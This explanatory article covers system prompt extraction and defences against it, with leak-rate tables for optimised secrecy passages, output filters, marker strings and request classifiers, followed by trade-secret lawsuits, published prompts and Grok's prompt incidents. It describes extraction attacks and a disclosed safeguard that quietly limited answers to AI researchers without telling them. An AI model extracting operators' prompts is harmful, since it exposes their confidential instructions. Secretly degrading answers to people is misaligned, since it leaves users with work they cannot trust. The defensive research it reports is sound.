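A_def is the average attention weight on the secrecy instruction's tokens, and A_adv is the average on the tokens of the attacker's request. In three small open models, the instruction's share of this weight tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, starting with the first token of the answer. The request's tokens had slightly higher scores, probably because they were more closely related to what the model was about to write, and the exponential in the attention formula turned this small difference in scores into a large difference in weight. This pattern plausibly explains why secrecy instructions fail, but it is a correlation and may not hold for larger models.

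### Rewording the prompt to leak less

Some researchers search for wording that works better. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, add a short protective passage to the end of the system prompt. A language model proposes five versions, software tests them, and the best results guide the next proposals. The search tries to minimise

score = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

L measures how much of the prompt leaks under 50 test attacks, with most weight on the worst leaks. U is the quality of the model's ordinary answers relative to their quality without the passage. The second term is a penalty that applies only if U falls below 0.9. For example, a passage with L = 0.30 and U = 0.95 scores 0.30. A passage with L = 0.10 and U = 0.85 scores 0.10 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.10, so the search rejects it even though less of the prompt leaks.

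Jawad and Brunel tested the finished passages on three OpenAI models, using attacks that were not used in the search. The table shows how often an attempt revealed the meaning of the system prompt, averaged over 30 prompts written in the style of real applications.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| False instruction placed first as a decoy | 39% | 41% | 32% |
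| Plain secrecy instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Filter for the prompt's wording | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Optimised passage | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The optimised passage leaked least on two of the three models and nearly matched the filter on the third. Answer quality stayed between 99.7% and 101.9% of its original level. But Jawad and Brunel measured quality by how close the answers were in meaning to reference answers, and these scores can miss a small change that matters, such as a wrong transfer limit.

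The leak rates are also averages over 59 attack requests, so an attacker who tries them all has a better chance of success than the rates in the table. Using the passage adds almost no overhead, but finding it takes many model calls, and Jawad and Brunel warn that the passage may not protect against new kinds of attack.

Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite whole system prompts in a single pass. The new versions stated more explicitly what the model must keep secret and put secrecy ahead of users' requests. The test used 46 prompts that the models protected when asked directly but often revealed when asked indirectly. For one of the most successful kinds of indirect request, the leak rate fell from 91% to 41% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 63% to 7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 87% to 61%, and three of the 13 listed kinds of request worked slightly more often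 after the rewrite.

The study did not measure whether the rewritten prompts made the assistants less useful. Many of the test prompts contained keys or other confidential details, and even the 7% rate would be far too high for those. Better wording can make casual extraction harder, but passwords still aren't safe in a system prompt.

### Checking the answers

An operator can also inspect each answer before the user sees it. The filter in the table blocks any answer that contains five consecutive words from the system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it cut the leak rate from 59% to 3%. But when the attacks asked for the text in another language, the filter reduced the rate only from 59% to 48%, because a translation shares few words with the original. Against these attacks, the optimised passage still held the rate to 6%.

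Such a filter can also block honest answers. If the bank's system prompt includes "customers can transfer up to $5,000 a day", the filter would stop the assistant from telling a customer this in the same words.

A marker string avoids this problem. The developer plants a random code in the system prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did in their tests, and the software blocks any answer that contains it. The code has no other use, so false alarms should be extremely rare, and checking for it takes almost no computing. However, the check misses a leak if the answer omits or changes the code, so a marker is better for detecting leaks than for preventing them.

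More elaborate checks look at how probable an answer is. PromptKeeper uses these probabilities to detect likely leaks and replaces suspicious answers with new ones written under a dummy prompt. Yang and colleagues compared PromptKeeper with six other defences on three small open models, using 50 realistic system prompts and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model graded the results from 1 to 10.

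| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or decoys (four versions) | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Trained vectors in place of readable text (two versions) | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–5.3 |

PromptKeeper relies on harmless answers being fairly predictable, but real applications get open-ended questions with varied answers. It therefore wrongly flags some good answers as leaks and replaces them with worse ones.

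The defences in the last row leave the model almost nothing to recite, because they replace the system prompt's text with numbers trained to make the model behave the same way. But the training examples can't cover everything a complicated prompt requires, so some of the intended behaviour is lost. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, so most customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude can't use these defences.

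Yang and colleagues also designed a defence that keeps the readable prompt and adds a few trained vectors after the secrecy instruction to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. In their tests, the prompt leaked about as little as with the two defences in the last row, and the quality of the model's answers was over 33% higher on average. This defence also requires access to the model's internals.

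### Detecting extraction requests

The last kind of defence tries to block extraction requests before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, called AdvGuard. A classifier first judges each request separately. AdvGuard then links similar requests within a session, and a second classifier looks for repeated rewordings of the same attempt.

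Nayan and colleagues mixed attack requests with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the mixture. They also ran two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Without a defence, these attacks recovered 73% to 95% of system prompts exactly, but with AdvGuard they recovered at most 1%. PromptKeeper did equally well by this measure. This comparison covered only leaks, not the quality of ordinary answers, so it is consistent with the poor results that Yang and colleagues reported for PromptKeeper.

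AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per request, which few users would notice. False positives are a bigger problem because they block harmless requests. The false positive rate reached 3.4%, although it was below 1% in most of the mixed tests. When the second classifier flags a session, AdvGuard also refuses the user's later requests in that session, so one false positive can end a conversation.

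The tests of AdvGuard used English requests and fairly small models, including GPT-2 from 2019. AdvGuard also can't connect requests from separate accounts, and an attacker who needs only one or two requests leaves little pattern to detect. It may be worth using temporarily if a developer can't yet move a valuable secret out of the prompt. But an operator whose prompt contains only a persona and some public rules would be turning away real customers to protect text of little use to an attacker.

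## System prompts as business secrets and as public documents

A system prompt can interest a competitor even if it would be useless to an attacker. One company has sued three rivals in disputes that included attempts to extract its prompt. Other companies publish at least part of their prompts so that users can see some of the instructions behind the answers they get.

### What a competitor gains

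Many companies build products on a model rented from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Their competitors can rent the same model, so the system prompt may be much of what distinguishes a product. Jawad and Brunel call it the "secret sauce" of such products.

Suppose a start-up spends six months getting a rented model to draft good letters about insurance claims. It tries hundreds of wordings on old claims and ends up with four pages of instructions. A rival who obtains those pages and rents the same model could offer a similar product within days. But the rival would not have the old claims that the start-up used for testing. If some instructions stop working with a new version of the model, the start-up can use those claims to find out which ones, while the rival has to guess or extract the prompt again.

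A system prompt is worth less if the product depends on things that a rival can't copy from the prompt. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence, a US company that offers an AI assistant to doctors, called its prompt one of its "crown jewels" and argued that a competitor who had it could skip years of work and millions of dollars of research. But the company also wrote that its product stands out because it draws on new medical research as it appears, and described a model trained for medicine and a partnership with the New England Journal of Medicine. A competitor with only the prompt would have none of these, so the years and millions look more like what it took to build the whole product.

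In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. Their software classified about 58% of the words as instructions for tools and protocols, and over 80% in prompts for coding agents. Much of that text is useless to a competitor who doesn't have the same tools. It also goes out of date quickly, because vendors often add, remove or replace thousands of words between versions. The percentages are approximate, because in a check the software chose the right category for only 35 of 48 passages.

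### Evidence of copying

*PromptCOS* (2025) mentions specialised markets for prompts, and *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) cites earlier work that automated every step from extracting an application's prompt to launching a copy. This evidence does not show how much business such copies take from the originals.

To look for copied text, Patsakis and colleagues counted sequences of five words:

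containment = (sequences that A shares with B) / (all sequences in A)

If a short prompt has 100 different sequences and 50 of them also appear in a longer prompt, the short prompt's containment is 50%, however long the other prompt is.

About half of the sequences in a prompt from Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt of Cline, another coding assistant. The sentence that identifies each assistant differs only in the name. Cline is open source, so Tencent would not have needed a leak to see its prompt. The prompts of Anthropic's assistant for Chrome and Perplexity's browser assistant also overlap, with a containment of 40%. Patsakis and colleagues note that they can't tell from the texts whether one company influenced the other or both followed a common convention.

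Prompts can also be similar in meaning while sharing almost no wording. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning, but only about 1% of the five-word sequences in the two prompts combined appear in both. The developers may have solved the same problems independently, or one may have paraphrased the other's prompt.

A company that suspects copying usually can't read its rival's prompt, so researchers are looking for evidence in the answers the rival's application gives. *PromptCOS* describes one approach, a watermark in the prompt that makes an application give a distinctive response to any question containing a secret trigger. A copier who rewrites the prompt might remove the watermark without noticing it.

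### Can an extractable prompt be a trade secret?

US law protects a trade secret without registration if it meets three conditions, which the law firm Ropes & Gray sets out in *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026). The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must not be generally known or easy to find out by proper means, and it must be valuable because others don't know it. To win a case, the owner must also show misappropriation, such as getting the secret through theft, deception or breach of a duty of confidentiality. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by studying it, is lawful.

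OpenEvidence tried to apply these rules in February 2025, when it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer registered with the identification number of a clinician in Florida and, in November 2024, sent dozens of messages designed to make OpenEvidence's chatbot reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence called this prompt injection in its complaint, but the alleged conduct is attempted prompt extraction.

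OpenEvidence said it had protected its system prompt by encrypting its code, banning extraction in its terms of use and training the model to resist extraction attempts. It also said that employees had signed confidentiality agreements and that only the few who worked on the prompt could read it.

Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to extract its prompt, and had not told the court, even under seal, what was secret about it. Pathway added that its officer had used his real name, had no US identification number because he practises in Canada, and had done what OpenEvidence's own staff did when they tested Pathway's product.

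The chatbot's refusals suggested that OpenEvidence's secrecy measures worked, but also that Pathway had obtained nothing. If the chatbot had recited the prompt, OpenEvidence could have pointed to a loss, but Pathway could have replied that the text was available to anyone who asked. OpenEvidence tried to cover both possibilities by alleging "actual or threatened" misappropriation. US law lets courts forbid threatened misappropriation, but Pathway argued that an attempt alone does not break the law.

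The harder legal question is whether extraction counts as reverse engineering. OpenEvidence compared fair testing to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it, and extraction to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. Law Bulletin Media (2025), however, cites a 2012 decision by a federal court in California that violating a product's terms does not make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

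Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare a system prompt to source code. A company can sell a program and keep its source code secret because the code is hard to recover from the finished product. But a chatbot is designed to answer questions and may reveal its instructions. If someone with legitimate access gets the instructions just by asking, a court could well consider them easy to find out. The court could also decide that extracting them is improper, especially if the terms of use forbid it.

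How the person got access may therefore matter more than how they worded their questions. Someone who registers with another person's credentials is easier to accuse of deception than a member of the public who asks a free chatbot about its instructions. OpenEvidence's free public version allowed only two questions a week, which weakens Pathway's argument that anyone could have sent the same messages.

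A court also can't make a published prompt secret again. Once the text is in a public collection, its owner will struggle to argue that it isn't generally known, at least when suing someone who had no part in the leak.

A company that makes no effort to protect its prompt can't claim it as a trade secret, so companies have a legal reason to use defences that engineers consider weak. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* suggests that filters and access controls could help a company in court even after an extraction succeeds, because they show that the company meant to keep the prompt secret. An instruction not to reveal the prompt might also help for this reason, even if the model often fails to follow it.

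### Terms of use, computer access and copyright

OpenEvidence's other claims did not depend on the prompt being a trade secret. The company argued that Pathway had accepted the terms of use by registering and had then broken them. Pathway replied that terms that users never have to accept are not binding in Massachusetts, and that the chat had done no harm.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Pathway Medical cited rulings that the law does not cover public websites and that breaking a site's terms is not enough by itself to violate it. OpenEvidence had the stronger argument about its full version, which it restricted to healthcare professionals. It also claimed to have spent well over $5,000 on investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway argued that the law addresses technical damage,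 such as corrupted files or a service that stops working.

Copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a protected work. Pathway cited a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office, which it said concluded that adversarial prompts do not count as circumvention because they are technically no different from ordinary ones. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Sookman reports that a New York court similarly ruled in December 2025 that a company does not break this law by ignoring robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay away from parts of a website. Like robots.txt, an instruction to keep a prompt secret is only a request, though the model can act on it by refusing to reveal the prompt.

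Copyright might stop a competitor from copying a long prompt word for word. But it protects only the wording, so a competitor could paraphrase the prompt and keep most of the benefit.

### How the lawsuits ended

OpenEvidence brought three cases in 2025, and none produced a ruling on whether extraction is an improper means of learning a trade secret.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
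| Pathway Medical | Its chief medical officer tried to extract the system prompt | OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 |
| Doximity, a digital platform for doctors | Its engineers posed as doctors to extract the prompt | The companies settled in October 2026 |
| Veracity-Health | It asked over 600 questions to build an imitation of the model | The companies reached a settlement in October 2025 |

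The Pathway case ended because Doximity bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence dropped the suit "without prejudice", meaning it could sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

In that case, Doximity also argued that the prompt could not be secret if any member of the public could ask for it. OpenEvidence responded by withdrawing its trade-secret and copyright claims, so the judge never had to decide the question. Steptoe reports that the defendants later admitted causing questions about a system prompt to be sent to OpenEvidence's platform. OpenEvidence's contract claim survived a second motion to dismiss, which means only that it could continue if the alleged facts were true. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October 2026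 that the companies had settled.

Contract law has therefore held up best so far, but terms of use bind only the people who agreed to them. A competitor who finds the prompt in a public collection may never have agreed to them.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its Claude apps but omits the tool descriptions and the longer versions that some chats use. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of the published prompts, including Fable 5's, with leaked prompts for the same models.

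| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share on tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Multiplying these averages gives about 1,060 words on safety in a published prompt and about 1,800 in a leaked one. Someone who reads only the published version would overestimate the share of the prompt that is about safety and might still miss some of the safety rules. Both figures are rough, because the software was right about only four of the six safety passages in the check, and nobody has confirmed that the leaked files are complete or accurate.

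In most pairs, the leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 38%. The two texts may have come from different dates or settings, or the leaked copy may be unreliable.

Publication is still unusual. Of the study's 407 prompts, collected in June and July 2026, only 31 were labeled "official", all from Anthropic. The count misses some published prompts, such as those in OpenAI's and Google's open-source coding tools. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, but it is not ChatGPT's system prompt. xAI began publishing prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after two embarrassing incidents.

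### What the Grok prompts revealed

In February 2025, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, who spread the most misinformation on the social network X. They found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction. The executive added that xAI deliberately did not protect its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

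In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where outsiders could see what had changed between versions.

Outsiders had reason to check Grok's published prompt in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The prompt had a new line instructing the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This gave outsiders a plausible explanation within hours, and xAI deleted the line. But the company later blamed a change elsewhere in its software, which had activated outdated code, and quoted other instructions as the cause.

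A published system prompt can't explain behaviour that comes from training. The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, though nothing in its system prompt told it to. xAI explained that the model had identified its maker and searched for its maker's views.

### What governments ask for

Some governments now treat the system prompt as something a vendor may have to disclose. A US executive order of July 2025 requires AI models bought by federal agencies to be free of ideological bias. Under the order, vendors can be open about any ideological judgements in a model by disclosing its system prompt or by offering other documents instead. In the same month, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that asks developers of the most capable models to include the system prompt in the safety report they send to the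 EU's AI Office.

Neither measure requires companies to publish their prompts. The binding duties that Steptoe describes in the EU's AI Act concern how developers train and test a model and what data they use.

### A hidden rule that did not need a leak

The most controversial hidden rule in Fable 5 became public without any prompt extraction. In the system card, a long report released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that the system would identify requests for help developing frontier language models and limit how useful its answers were, without telling the user.

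AI researchers objected strongly. The system card disclosed the safeguard, but not when it was affecting a person's work. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was incapable of a better one or the safeguard had limited it, and anyone measuring the model's ability in this field might have recorded too low a score.

Within days, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as blocked cybersecurity and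 biology requests already did.

Anthropic's original reasoning was plausible, because a notice after every block helps an attacker find a wording that works. But the secrecy left honest users with answers they couldn't trust. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Publishing the system prompt would not necessarily have revealed this safeguard, since it could work entirely outside the prompt.

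### Secrecy or accountability?

The best argument for secrecy is that few companies will pay for months of testing if a competitor can extract the resulting prompt in an afternoon. Gershenson and Pope think that treating extraction as lawful reverse engineering could discourage some innovation but might also push companies to build better defences. The argument for secrecy is strongest for a small company that rents its model and has little else to protect.

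The best argument for publishing system prompts is that a developer can change what a chatbot tells millions of people by adding one sentence, within minutes and without retraining, and most of them would never notice. This argument is strongest for the large general-purpose assistants, whose developers also have the least to lose, because a competitor who copies the prompt still doesn't have the model. Anthropic has published its core prompts since 2024 and remains one of the leading developers.

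The two arguments conflict most in a case like OpenEvidence's. The company considers its prompt a commercial secret, but doctors use its answers to make decisions about patients. If such a prompt favoured one manufacturer's drugs, doctors would want to know. An independent auditor or a regulator, bound by a duty of confidentiality, could check it for hidden bias without giving the text to competitors.

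Without such a check, outsiders have to rely on extraction, and contract terms can make that risky. Steptoe advises developers to ban extraction explicitly in their terms of use. Such a ban would apply to researchers looking for hidden rules as well as to competitors.
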